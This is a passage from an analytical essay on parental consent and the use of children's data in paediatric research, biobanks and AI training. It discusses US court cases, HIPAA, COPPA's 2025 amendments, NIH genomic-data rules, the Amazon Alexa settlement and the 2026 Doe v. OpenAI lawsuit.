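Maryland's highest court went further than the federal rules in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001). In the 1990s, researchers at the Baltimore institute studied cheaper ways of reducing lead paint in old rental houses. They arranged different levels of repair, encouraged landlords to rent to families with young children, and tracked the lead in the dust and the children's blood. Two families sued after their children had raised lead levels. One mother said the researchers had taken months to tell her about the lead dust they had found in her home.

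A lower court had ruled that the researchers owed the children no special legal duty. The higher court reversed that ruling and sent the cases back for trial. It also held that a parent cannot consent to a child taking part in non-therapeutic research that carries any risk to the child's health. Researchers protested that this would stop nearly all paediatric research, since even a blood test can cause a bruise. The court then explained that by "any risk" it meant any identifiable risk beyond the minimal risk found in any activity.

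On that reading, a Maryland parent may agree to minimal-risk research but apparently not to the minor increase over minimal risk that federal rules permit. The families in *Grimes* had signed consent forms, but the court did not accept that their signatures justified the risk. The ruling binds only Maryland and concerns injury to health. A parent whose child's scans were used to train a commercial model would struggle to rely on it, because the likely harm is a loss of privacy.

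### How medical records fall outside the rules

Subpart D protects "human subjects". Under the general federal research rules, a person is a human subject if a researcher interacts with her or uses private information from which the researcher could readily identify her. If a hospital de-identifies 50,000 children's scans and passes them to a developer, the developer is not studying human subjects, so nobody has to classify the risk, obtain the parents' permission or seek the children's assent.

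The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records, which are the same for children and adults. They can remove a fixed list of 18 identifiers, including names, full-face photographs and most dates, or have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small.

Researchers may not need permission even if the records still identify the child. One exemption covers the secondary use of identifiable health information when HIPAA already regulates that use as research. Researchers then need permission only under HIPAA, and a privacy board can waive it. For studies outside the exemption, a review board can waive permission if the research poses minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and could not practicably use de-identified data instead. Sezgin and Boch (2026), in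 *The pediatric AI readiness framework*, list institutional review, data-use agreements and privacy law, but not parental permission, as the typical constraints on developers who reuse de-identified records.

One argument for this arrangement is that a model trained on adult hearts or lungs can misread a child's. Sezgin and Boch report that children supply less than 1% of public medical imaging data, and that only 19% of the paediatric devices cleared for use had used paediatric training data. If hospitals had to trace every family, they would miss families who had moved or who spoke another language, and the resulting model would probably work worst for those families' children. Researchers would also have to keep the names and addresses that de-identification removes. Because no one touches the child and the privacy risk is small, the arrangement might meet even McCormick's narrow conditions.

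But families care about more than whether their child can be identified. Under Subpart D, a board also looks at scientific merit and, in the riskier categories, at whether the knowledge concerns the child's own condition. A developer with de-identified scans can skip that review and use them for a product that has nothing to do with children. De-identification also makes the decision harder to reverse, because nobody can find the child's record again to remove it or to ask for her own consent when she grows up. And it is harder to argue that asking for consent is impracticable when the hospital still sees the family every few months.

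A sensible middle position would continue to allow de-identified research without individual permission when it serves children's health, but would require that families be notified and allowed to refuse. Refusals would make the data a little less representative. Developers could measure that effect, but they cannot measure the objections of families who were never told.

Some researchers avoid the question by excluding children. In the Mayo Clinic's *Longitudinal and Multimodal Recording System to Capture Real-World Patient-Clinician Conversations*, a protocol for collecting consultations for AI research, staff do not record if a minor is in the room. In Saudi Arabia, *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* included child patients with the spoken consent of a parent or guardian, and its review board considered the study minimal risk. The Mayo rule protects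 children's privacy but adds to the shortage of data that makes medical AI less reliable for children.

### Recommendations for children's data

Muralidharan, Burgart and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for the use of pediatric data in artificial intelligence*, proposed a framework to fill some of these gaps. They called it ACCEPT-AI, for age, communication, consent and assent, equity, protection of data, and technological considerations. They ask researchers to record who consented for the child, how, and whether a custody dispute or court order affects that person's authority. They also recommend that researchers seek assent in a way that suits the child's development, record the child's age at the time, and tell families before they agree whether anyone will be able to remove the data later.

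The most demanding recommendation from Muralidharan and colleagues is that researchers should use children's data only where it meets a clear need of children. They apply this to a public database of skin images in which researchers find unlabelled pictures of children. The researchers should explain why they need the pictures and how they will limit the risk, but the framework does not require them to trace the families. The framework is not binding, and when it appeared it had not yet been through a formal process for reaching expert consensus. It is mainly useful as a list of questions that a review board could ask, even about data outside Subpart D.

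Emergencies are harder, since parents cannot weigh a consent form while doctors are trying to restart their child's heart. Some hospitals already record paediatric resuscitations, and the footage can be used to train staff and develop AI. De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is in the Room?*, propose that the hospital start recording on its own authority and contact the family within 48 hours. Parents could then allow or refuse each use separately, and the strictest setting would apply until they answered. The paper is a position paper with no interviews or sample of its own, despite its subtitle, "Stakeholder Perspectives", and the researchers say hospitals still need to test whether the scheme is workable and acceptable to families.

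Two days may be too soon for parents whose child is still in intensive care or has died. But under the strict default, a family who cannot face the message loses nothing by ignoring it. De Masi and colleagues ask readers to imagine a girl resuscitated at three who learns at eighteen that a company trained AI on the footage. Their scheme would let her parents prevent that, though she would still have had no say.

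### Face photographs and chest X-rays

Two of the examples in ACCEPT-AI show what happens when someone actually applies the risk test. In one, a hospital enrols children in a study that trains a model on recognisable photographs of vascular malformations, which are abnormal blood vessels, on the face. The other concerns chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. Suppose that the X-rays come from existing files and that the hospital has de-identified them. Neither project then carries much physical risk, so the comparison turns on privacy:

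expected harm = chance of a leak × chance that someone recognises the child × harm if they do

If, purely for illustration, each dataset has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking and a viewer has an even chance of recognising a child from her face, the chance of exposure is 1 in 200. If the chance of recognising her from an X-ray is 1 in 10,000, the chance of exposure is 1 in a million. An X-ray is not perfectly anonymous, because someone who already had a named scan of the same child might match the two.

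A 1 in 200 chance that strangers will link a child's face to her medical file is probably a greater risk than she faces in daily life, although people who know her can already see the malformation. But if the hospital cut the chance of a leak to 1 in 10,000, the chance of exposure would fall to 1 in 20,000, and a board could reasonably call the study minimal risk and accept one parent's permission with the child's assent.

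Without that security, the board would have to consider the category for a minor increase over minimal risk. The study might qualify, since doctors already photograph these children at clinic visits and the research concerns their own condition. The board would still have to find the knowledge expected from the study vitally important, and both parents would normally have to agree. If the hospital wanted the same photographs to train a general face-recognition product, the study would not qualify, because the product has nothing to do with the children's disorder.

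Using the X-rays would easily pass the test as minimal risk. A board that applied the test would then ask for a parent's permission and a teenager's assent, or decide whether to waive them. But because the X-rays are de-identified, no board has to apply it, and nobody has to ask what the model is for. In another example, Muralidharan and colleagues describe researchers who train a model on a public set of chest X-rays that mixes children with adults and has no age labels, then use it only on adults. The privacy risk to each child is just as low, but the children get nothing from the model, and their scans may make it less accurate for the adults. The project would therefore not meet even McCormick's condition that the research promise considerable benefit to others.

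## Can a parent agree to uses nobody can yet describe?

Parents who let a hospital use a chest X-ray for a pneumonia study know what the study is for. Biobanks, however, collect samples such as blood or tissue, usually linked to the donors' health records, and most of the research they support has not been planned when the donor signs. Similarly, a company that wants to license children's scans or recordings for AI seldom knows which models it will be training in five years.

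### Five kinds of consent

Suppose a biobank wants a blood sample from a three-year-old with asthma. Under specific consent, her mother agrees to one defined study, and researchers must ask her again before starting another. The mother always knows what she is agreeing to, but the biobank must keep track of her address for years, and she may tire of the letters. Tiered consent lets her choose from a list of uses at the start. She might allow research on asthma and other childhood diseases but not commercial research. This takes more thought at the start, and the list can include only uses that somebody has already imagined.

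Under broad consent, the mother agrees once to a range of future research, and a committee checks each new study against what the biobank told her. Blanket consent is also given once, but it sets no limits on later use and promises no such check. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes a model that replaces the single form with a personal digital interface connecting participants and researchers. Under this model, the mother could learn of new studies on her phone and change her choices over time. It works only if she keeps reading the messages, for fifteen years if her child is three.

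People use these labels differently. In *'It is an entrustment'*, a paper on genomic research in sub-Saharan Africa, broad consent can cover future research "of any kind at any time" as long as suitable governance is in place. European law is stricter. The European Data Protection Board, quoted in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025), holds that researchers cannot rely on broad consent to use health data for just any unspecified future research and must name particular areas and types of question. According to *Dynamic Consent: a potential solution to some of the challenges of modern biomedical research*, Sweden's data regulator temporarily suspended LifeGene, a population biobank that had already recruited many participants, because it thought their broad consent described the research too vaguely.

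US research rules have allowed broad consent for identifiable samples and data since 2018, and the consent form may state that the period of use is indefinite. But Rothstein and colleagues point out that American researchers may not seek broad consent, because they don't need consent to use de-identified material.

### Agreeing to a system of governance

Critics of broad consent argue that consent must be informed. Nobody can tell the mother the risks of a study that a scientist will design in 2040, so her signature can hardly count as informed consent to it. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* defends the practice, but first reports the critics' view that it is just a convenient way to keep research moving.

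The usual reply is that the mother is agreeing to a set of rules rather than to the 2040 study itself, a view summed up in the title of an editorial by Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord (2015), *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance*. The rules cover who may apply for the samples, which purposes are allowed, who decides and how the biobank protects the data, and she can understand them today. *The Biobank Consent Debate against meta consent* explains why this might count as real consent. People can consent to a set of actions as well as to a single one, provided that somebody at least partly independent monitors which actions belong to the set. Parents already do something like this when they enrol a child in a school. They don't approve every lesson, but they know roughly who sets the curriculum, and they can take the child out.

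A committee can check a study's risks and whether it fits the biobank's purposes, but it cannot know that this particular mother objects to patents on genes. She might reasonably object to a study that is well within the rules. *Broad Consent for Research With Biological Samples* (Grady, Eckstein and colleagues, 2015) offers a partial remedy from a workshop of bioethicists. They proposed broad consent at the start, oversight afterwards and, when feasible, continuing information to donors, who could then leave if they disliked what they read.

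Consent to unknown future uses is in one respect easier to justify when a parent signs for a child. A parent deciding for an infant uses the best-interests standard, which is mostly a question of risk, and good governance can limit risk even in studies nobody has planned. The infant does not yet have values that an unforeseen study could offend. She will develop them later, but by then she will have the right to withdraw.

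The right to withdraw is weaker than it looks. Rothstein and colleagues call it an opt-out that the individual has to initiate, and they doubt that many people remember decades later what they signed. They describe a healthy 25-year-old who gives a biobank a blood sample and unlimited access to her future health records. Over the years those records come to include mental illness, substance use or domestic violence, and nobody asks her again. A newborn's case is more extreme because her record is almost empty when her parents sign, and everything sensitive in it will be added later. She never signed anything herself, so unless her parents tell her, she may never learn that she can withdraw.

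Rothstein and colleagues recommend limiting US researchers' access to identifiable future records to a fixed period, such as five years, after which researchers would have to ask people again. They expect researchers to object that some people will be impossible to find, and answer that the biobank would lose only the newer records and keep the samples and information it already had. They also reject the objection that some people would refuse, because a right to stop taking part is no use if researchers may override it to get better data. The new European Health Data Space, an EU law on sharing electronic health records, is a step in this direction because it limits research permits to ten years, although researchers can request ten more.

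UK Biobank asks its participants, who are adults choosing for themselves, to allow access to their records "even after my incapacity or death". A parent who signed the same words for a baby would be making a lifelong choice for someone else, the kind of decision Feinberg wanted parents to leave open.

### Blood spots from newborn babies

The largest test of these ideas came from newborn screening, which nobody planned as a biobank. Soon after birth, a nurse pricks a baby's heel and puts a few drops of blood on a card, and a laboratory screens them for rare diseases that need early treatment. Michigan has screened newborns this way since 1965 and now tests for more than 50 conditions. Some blood is always left over, and several US states kept it and let researchers use it, often without telling the parents.

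Five parents in Texas sued the state in 2009 after learning that it had been storing the spots for years without asking. The state settled that year and agreed to destroy more than five million samples. The Texas Tribune then found that health officials had given about 800 spots, without names, to a US military laboratory that was building a DNA database to help identify people. Few parents would have guessed that use when their baby was screened, and a committee bound to a stated medical purpose would probably have rejected it. Texas now destroys the spots within two years unless a parent agrees to longer storage.

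Nine families sued in Minnesota over the state's use of newborns' blood spots. In 2011 the state's Supreme Court held that the spots were genetic information under a state privacy law, so officials needed written consent to use them for anything beyond screening. Minnesota then destroyed about a million samples. In 2014 the legislature changed the law to let the state keep the spots and use them for research unless parents objected.

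Michigan's case lasted longest. Nine children and their parents sued in 2018, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Legal challenges to dried blood spot use in Michigan*. They argued that the state had violated the children's protection against unreasonable searches and seizures, and the parents' constitutional right to direct their children's medical care. The trial court dismissed the case. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the claims about storing and using the blood spots, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court allows parents' claims against Michigan*.

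Unlike Texas and Minnesota before their lawsuits, Michigan had asked parents' permission for outside research since 2010. But it asked just after the birth, with a box to tick on a form. Judge Thomas Ludington found the form inadequate, partly because it didn't mention that scientists paid for the blood spots. In 2022 he wrote that there was "no evidence of plaintiff-parents' informed consent to sell" them, CBS News reported. The form also didn't mention that the police could sometimes get access to the spots, according to Michigan Public (2023). That year, Ludington ordered the state to return the nine children's samples, destroy them or get consent.

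In June 2025 the Sixth Circuit reversed him by three votes to none. It held that parents have a constitutional right to direct their children's medical care, but that storing blood spots is not treatment. The other uses, including research and the identification of victims, did not "constitute medical care for the child who provided the blood spots", Judge Richard Griffin wrote (quoted in Michigan Public, 2025). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the parents' appeal in March 2026, according to Law360's *Adam Kanuszewski, et al v. MI Dept of Health & Human Svcs*, so the ruling stands. The two sides have since been arguing over $372,400 in legal fees, which the state calls excessive, according to Law360's *Mich. Fights Atty Fee Demand in Newborn Blood Spot Lawsuit*.

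This reasoning is the reverse of Paul Ramsey's. Ramsey protected the child by denying parents the power to agree to research that does nothing for the child. The Sixth Circuit held that parents' constitutional right does not cover such research, which protected the programme by letting the state proceed without them. Both conclusions leave parents with nothing to decide. The court was interpreting the Constitution, and a legislature could still require consent, as Texas has done. Parents' objections led Texas and Minnesota to destroy millions of samples, so a developer would be wrong to read the ruling as evidence that parents do not mind.

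### Asking before the birth

Midwives and researchers for England's Generation Study ask parents to enrol their baby during pregnancy, when they have weeks to think about it and the mother is not recovering from labour. Genomics England, a government-owned company, is running the study with the National Health Service. It aims to read the whole genomes of 100,000 newborns to look for more than 200 rare conditions that doctors can treat early. The study is separate from the ordinary heel prick, so a baby whose parents decline still gets the routine tests.

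Parents who join also agree that their baby's genome and health records will go into the National Genomic Research Library. Approved researchers, including some from companies, can study these records inside a secure system. This is broad consent, since neither the parents nor Genomics England knows what those researchers will want to find out. Families can withdraw, and the organisers plan to contact the children at 16 so they can decide for themselves whether to stay.

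The Generation Study's timing is clearly better than Michigan's, but the study ties research to a genetic test that parents want. A couple who want the test but not the library cannot have one without the other, whereas a Michigan mother could leave the research box blank and lose nothing. The ideal programme would probably combine the English timing with a separate question about research. Some parents would then refuse the library, so researchers would have fewer genomes, though still far more than Texas was left with.

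### Asking the child at eighteen

*When Children Become Adults* objects to the word "re-consent" because the child never consented. The word is still used, and most people like the idea. In *Biobanking and consenting to research*, a study of young people in North East England, about three quarters wanted researchers to contact them again when they were older. A Canadian survey described in *Paediatric biobanking for health* found weaker support. Between 50% and 55% of the adolescents thought it important that researchers contact them before reusing the samples, compared with nearly two thirds of their parents.

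Biobanks seek re-consent much less often than people say they should. In *Re-consent practices in biobanks in Japan*, roughly 70% of the people involved with biobanks considered re-consent necessary, but only 25% of the biobanks carried it out. In interviews for *From consent to participatory governance*, researchers who work with stem-cell collections gave some of the reasons. Some did not have the donors' contact details, and some feared that a reminder would lead donors to withdraw. No interviewee knew of a standard procedure. Fear of withdrawal is a poor reason not to ask, because it means expecting donors to say no.

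Few studies report what happens when researchers ask people enrolled as children whether they want to stay in a study as adults. *An Update From the Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry* (Hess, Indelicato and colleagues, 2018) gives the most direct figures, from a registry of children who had proton radiotherapy for tumours. At one hospital, 28 patients had turned 18 since their parents enrolled them. Six agreed to stay in the registry, two declined and 20 never answered.

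The numbers are tiny, but the result depends heavily on how the registry treats people who do not reply. If it removes them, it loses 22 of the 28, and if it keeps them, it loses two. The registry first removed them and later switched to keeping them. Under either rule, only eight people decided for themselves, because the other 20 did not reply. Some of the 20 probably never saw the letter, and others may not have wanted a reminder of having had cancer.

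*Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* reports a larger study, in which a team tried to reach 1,833 adults who had joined lung cancer studies and ask whether researchers could put their data in a national database. The team could not locate 37% of them. Another 42.3% agreed, 5.3% refused, and most of the rest said they would return the form but never did. Among those the team found, about two thirds agreed and fewer than one in ten refused. The main obstacles were old addresses and unreturned forms. Former child participants may be even harder to trace, since the address on file was their parents'.

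According to *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking*, Hartsock and colleagues propose that when someone enrolled as a child never answers a biobank's request for consent, what the biobank may do should depend on her age at enrolment. If she was older than 12, it may keep her samples after a good-faith effort to reach her, perhaps three attempts. If she was younger, it needs her actual consent. This makes sense because a 14-year-old has usually given her own assent, so keeping her samples continues something she once agreed to. For someone enrolled as a baby, the only agreement on record is her parents', and they no longer have the authority to consent for her.

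Applied to newborns, the strict half of that proposal might remove most people from a biobank. If young adults from a collection of 100,000 newborns answered at the same rate as the proton patients, only about 21,000 would remain, and they would probably not be typical of the rest. In the Canadian survey, about half the adolescents and parents accepted continued use if researchers could not reach the person. A reasonable compromise would extend the argument that Rothstein and colleagues make about adults. The biobank would keep what it already had on anyone who did not answer, but would stop adding new health records and perhaps allow only research close to the original purpose. This works only for records that the biobank has not fully de-identified.

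### Genomic data and generative models

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has had to decide whether limits on the use of data still apply once the data has trained a model. The NIH expects the researchers it funds to deposit large sets of human genomic data in controlled-access databases. According to the Federal Register (2026), the institution that deposits the data certifies that it is appropriate to share. Other scientists then request access from an NIH data access committee, which approves or rejects the request. Scientists who receive the data may not share it with anyone not named in their request.

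In March 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* extended these terms to generative models. NIH now treats a generative model trained on controlled-access data, including its parameters, as a "Data Derivative", so the restrictions on the data also apply to the model. Approved scientists may still train one if NIH has approved that use. They may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project. They also may not paste controlled data into public AI tools.

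Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* described the limits as a temporary pause, imposed because generative models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training data. Releasing a model could therefore amount to releasing somebody's genome. NIH asked for advice on technical ways to prevent this and said it intended to let researchers keep and share models eventually. In December, NIH (2025) proposed a single set of requirements for protecting research participants' data.

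The pause prevents a team that trains a useful model on the genomes of children with a rare disease from publishing it, so other teams have to apply for the same data and train their own, and outsiders cannot easily check the results. The policy also deals with leakage more than with purpose. A rule about memorisation does not help a parent who objects to a company profiting from her son's genome, although the access committee might have refused the company's request. Still, unlike de-identification, the NIH rule sets a point after which the use must end.

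### What an AI developer would have to offer

If broad consent is acceptable because of the governance behind it, a developer relying on it needs similar governance. In a biobank, one group holds the samples and another applies to use them. When a company trains models on recordings it collected, the same people want the data, approve its use and profit from the result. An internal review panel may catch some bad ideas, but it is hardly independent.

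Limiting consent to specific purposes is difficult mainly for general-purpose models. A developer can promise that a set of children's scans will train only models that detect lung disease, and an outsider could check that promise. But "improving our products" rules out almost nothing, and a chatbot that can write both contracts and bedtime stories has no narrower purpose to state. Consent on those terms is blanket consent, even if it is labeled broad. The Washington preschool form was between broad and blanket consent, with a review board behind it but no firm limit on purposes.

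Biobanks and AI developers are more alike on withdrawal than they may seem. A biobank can destroy a sample and refuse new studies, but it does not retract published papers. The Declaration of Taipei, the World Medical Association's statement on biobanks, applies the right to withdraw only to future use. A developer would still have a weak case for treating its finished model like a published paper. A paper on asthma genes reports an average that reveals almost nothing about one child, whereas a generative model may reproduce what it learned. People also keep using a model for new tasks for as long as it is in service, which they cannot do with a paper. NIH's decision to treat the model as a derivative of the data seems more accurate.

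A developer could still offer part of what a biobank does. Companies replace their models regularly, so a developer that tracks whose data it holds can leave a child's data out of the next model. Removing that data from the current model is much harder. But even a promise about the next model would let a family that changed its mind, or a daughter who turned 18, make a decision that had some effect.

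The simplest way to recreate a biobank's safeguards would be for the hospital to keep the children's scans on its own systems and let developers train models there. Each new model would need separate approval and would have to fit the purpose the hospital had described to parents. A hospital that earns a fee for every approval has an interest in saying yes, so someone else, perhaps a trustee or a committee that includes parents, would have to decide.

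## What must a company ask parents before a child's data trains its model?

Children also give data directly to companies when they play online games, talk to a voice assistant or ask a chatbot about homework. No review board or access committee oversees this collection. In the United States, their main protection is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 law that leaves the decision to parents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, writes the detailed rule. The FTC (2025) amended it for the first time since 2013 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

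### Who has to ask

COPPA protects children under 13. It covers commercial websites and apps that target children, and any other online service whose operator actually knows it is collecting personal information from a child. To decide whether a service targets children, the FTC considers factors such as its subject matter, music and animated characters, and the ages of people who use similar services.

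A service that appeals to children without mainly targeting them may ask users their age and apply COPPA only to those who give an age under 13. It must ask neutrally, so it may not fill in an age by default or encourage children to lie, but it doesn't have to check the answer. Some commenters urged the FTC to require a check, but it declined because it lacked the evidence to weigh the benefits against the burdens.

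The operator of a general chatbot has no duties under COPPA toward a ten-year-old who says she is twenty until it actually knows that she is a child.

### Notice and verifiable consent

When a nine-year-old talks to an animated bear in a storytelling app for young children, her name, photograph and voice recordings are personal information. The 2025 amendments added her voiceprint, the pattern software can use to recognise her voice. Before the company collects any of this, it must try to send her parent a notice that lists what it wants to collect, how it will use it, and who else will receive it and why. If the parent doesn't answer within a reasonable time, the company must delete the names and contact details it collected to ask for consent. Silence therefore cannot count as agreement, although it does when school researchers use "passive" consent.

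The company must then obtain verifiable parental consent, which means making reasonable efforts, given the available technology, to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent. The FTC lists methods that qualify. The parent can return a signed form, use a bank card that alerts the account holder to each transaction, or speak to trained staff by phone or video. The company can also check a government ID against a database, ask multiple-choice questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not answer, or compare a photo ID with a picture of the parent's face. If the company will not disclose the data to anyone else, an email or text message plus a confirming step is enough.

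Most of these methods show only that an adult is present. A matching driving licence shows that a man is who he says he is, but not that he is this child's father or has read the notice.

A parent who has agreed can later ask to see the child's data, forbid its further use or have it deleted. The company needs new consent for any material change in its practices, so an app that began training models after parents had signed up would probably have to ask them again. The company may keep the data only as long as it reasonably needs it for the specific purposes of collection, and never indefinitely. It must also publish a timetable for deletion.

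Under a narrow exception for voice recordings, the company may record a child's question without asking a parent if it collects nothing else about her, uses the recording only to answer her and deletes it immediately. The company therefore can't use this exception to train a model on the recording.

### Giving the data to another AI developer

COPPA has long let parents agree to a company's own use of a child's data while refusing disclosure to third parties. Since the 2025 amendments, the company must also get separate verifiable consent for disclosure, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. The FTC considers a disclosure integral if the company cannot provide what the customer asked for without it. One commenter's example was a gaming platform that passes a player's details to another company so that the virtual world will load.

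The FTC agreed with several commenters that AI training is never integral to a service. Disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" therefore need the separate consent, as do disclosures for advertising or for money. This interpretation appears in the FTC's published explanation of the rule but not in the provision itself, so a later Commission could change it more easily than it could amend the rule.

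The nine-year-old's mother would therefore have two decisions to make. She might let the app record her daughter so that the bear can talk to the girl, but refuse to let a speech-technology firm have the recordings. The company may not deny the girl access to the app because of that refusal. It may ask for both permissions at the same time or ask for the second later, but the mother must give the second one separately, and her consent does not count if the design tricks or pressures her into it. The Washington preschool form covered every use with one permission, so it would have failed this test if COPPA had applied to it.

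A cloud provider that only stores the recordings is not a third party, but it would become one if it trained its own models on them. Disclosure means releasing data in identifiable form, so a transcript with every identifying detail removed would probably fall outside the requirement. A voice recording would still be covered, because the rule treats any file containing a child's voice as personal information.

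### Training the company's own models

A company does not have to ask parents separately about training when the data stays inside the company. An advertising trade group asked the FTC whether keeping children's data to improve a product would break the new limits on retention. The FTC replied that a company may collect data for several purposes, including improving its service, if it discloses those purposes, its business need, and a date for deletion. Training a speech model on conversations with the bear could well count as improvement. If so, a single consent covers both the stories and the training.

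A mother who objects only to the training might then have to give up the app, because a company may end its service to a child whose parent forbids further use of the data. COPPA forbids companies from demanding more information than an activity reasonably requires, and parents cannot waive that protection. But that rule limits how much a company collects, and training reuses a recording of the girl's voice that the bear already needs in order to work.

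Treating a company's own training differently from training by other companies makes some sense for security, since every extra company that holds a recording might leak it, but much less sense for control. The effects of training are equally hard to reverse whoever does it, and the company could license the finished model to other firms without sharing any recordings. COPPA has no equivalent of the NIH policy that extends limits on genomic data to the models trained on it. The companies with the most to gain from children's conversations are also often the ones that already host them.

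According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025), the FTC also did not explain whether the consent requirement applies to training on data collected before the amendments took effect, what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training, or how the duty to delete applies to training data. A company that misinterprets these requirements could face a penalty of $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate.

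### The Alexa case

The FTC's best-known action over a company training its own models is its 2023 case against Amazon. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, records and transcribes what it hears after someone says its wake word. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, each linked to a parent's and containing the child's name, birth date and gender. According to the FTC, Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and even then it kept transcripts. For at least a year, it also gave 30,000 employees access to users' recordings, although many had no business need for them.

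Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to commands, to let parents review them and to improve speech recognition. The FTC objected that keeping the recordings compromised the children's privacy while giving Amazon valuable training data, since children speak differently from adults.

The Justice Department sued on the FTC's behalf, accusing Amazon of breaking COPPA by keeping children's data too long, failing to honour deletion requests and misinforming parents about their right to deletion. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, or at most about $31 for each child's profile. The order that the FTC announced also required Amazon to delete inactive child profiles and barred it from creating or improving any product with recordings that customers had asked it to delete. The announced terms did not require Amazon to delete models it had already trained. A federal judge approved the settlement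 that July, according to Tech.co's *Amazon Hit With $25m Fine Over How it Handles Children’s Data*. VentureBeat quoted Amazon as calling the change a "small modification to our already strong practices".

Samuel Levine, then the FTC's director of consumer protection, said that COPPA doesn't allow companies to keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". But Amazon settled, so no court tested the FTC's interpretation, and the FTC did not allege that Amazon needed separate consent for training. A company that disclosed training as a purpose, set a date for deletion and obeyed parents' requests might lawfully do much of what Amazon did with the recordings.

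### Data that came from somebody else

COPPA covers personal information that a company collects online from a child. The FTC applied this literally when commenters asked about age checks. It said that a company that learns a visitor's age from a reliable third party has not collected personal information under the rule.

By the same reasoning, COPPA does not cover a photograph that a father posts of his daughter, even if she is recognisable, or a hospital scan that a developer buys. It probably would not have covered the preschool footage either, because the researchers planned to film the children in a classroom.

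COPPA protects the youngest children least. A baby doesn't use apps, so nearly everything about her online comes from other people, and COPPA doesn't require a company to ask her parents before training on it. For older children, FTC guidance lets schools consent to some educational services in place of parents.

### Teenagers and the lawsuit against OpenAI

COPPA does not cover 13-year-olds, although contract law in most states treats people as minors until they are 18. *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in San Francisco on 13 October 2026, concerns this gap. A Hawaii mother using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on behalf of her daughter, 12, and her son, 16. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data*, she alleges that her daughter first asked ChatGPT about dinner and homework. Later the girl allegedly shared selfies because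 she was worried about acne, and asked what a normal weight was for her age. Her brother allegedly asked for relationship advice and uploaded photographs of himself.

OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. Doe alleges that a child only has to give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue", and that OpenAI never gets effective consent from the parent. She also alleges that OpenAI used children's conversations, photographs and voice recordings to profile them and train its models.

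Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) summarises the legal argument. One California statute provides that a minor's claim to have a parent's consent "shall not be considered to be consent". Another prevents minors from delegating power or making contracts about personal property that is not in their immediate possession or control. Doe's lawyers argue that the terms are therefore void, including the clause sending disputes to private arbitration. Under the usual rule, a minor's contract is only *voidable*, meaning that it stands until the minor cancels it. A void contract never had any effect, so OpenAI could not rely on it even for a teenager who was happy with the terms.

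OpenAI called the lawsuit "misguided" and pointed to its protections for younger users, according to *OpenAI sued over children safety and data use* (Arntz, 2026). By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had not filed an answer in court, and no judge had ruled on any of the claims.

OpenAI could deny that a chat message is the kind of property the second statute covers. It could also argue that COPPA overrides state law here, since COPPA bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with its own treatment of the same conduct. That argument seems stronger for children under 13 than for teenagers, whom COPPA does not cover. But COPPA could also hurt OpenAI. Arntz reports an allegation that a child under 13 kept using ChatGPT after telling it her age. If a court decided that this gave OpenAI actual knowledge that she was under 13, COPPA would require a parent's verifiable consent.

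Doe wants the court to let everyone in the US who accepted the terms as a minor, and has given ChatGPT data since November 2022, join the case. They would receive a share of OpenAI, or its cash value, in proportion to the tokens (words or fragments of words) that each contributed. Her lawyers compare OpenAI to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and owes the value of the wine. If, for illustration, a girl typed 200,000 tokens and OpenAI's models learned from 20 trillion, her share would be one part in 100 million, worth $10,000 in a company that the plaintiffs value at $1 trillion. That calculation ignores what the engineers, computers and investors contributed. If the court instead based her share on how much worse the models would be without her messages, as with the infant's cough recording, she would be owed almost nothing.

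Other lawsuits raise the same issue. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent and doing too little to find out which users are children. Florida, which sued in June, wants a court to bar OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice, parental consent and a way to opt out, according to the privacy group EPIC.

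### Do parents read, understand or refuse these requests?

Both sides are more confident than the evidence warrants. One industry programme that the FTC has approved to oversee companies' compliance reported that when a company offers card payment as a way to consent, up to 11% of parents choose it if they know they will get a refund. This suggests that parents dislike typing in card numbers for this purpose, but it doesn't show how many of the rest chose another method and how many gave up. The FTC has since dropped the requirement for a charge and expects more parents to use cards.

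Several companies and trade groups warned the FTC of "consent fatigue", in which parents who face too many requests stop considering them. The video game industry's association said parents are confused when a game's publisher asks for consent after they have given it to the console's maker. These concerns are plausible, but the businesses would benefit from asking less often. Children's advocates and other supporters of the separate consent argued that it would help parents choose more deliberately. The FTC agreed, but let companies decide when to ask, partly because it accepted that a rigid process could be a burden.

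In *Reforming Child Consent Under the GDPR*, the legal scholar Faisal (2025) concludes that relying on parents' digital literacy in Europe "is not functioning very well". Faisal based this judgment on earlier literature and did not survey parents. The Alexa case suggests another problem, because some parents asked Amazon to delete recordings but could not see that it had kept the transcripts.

### The case against relying on parents

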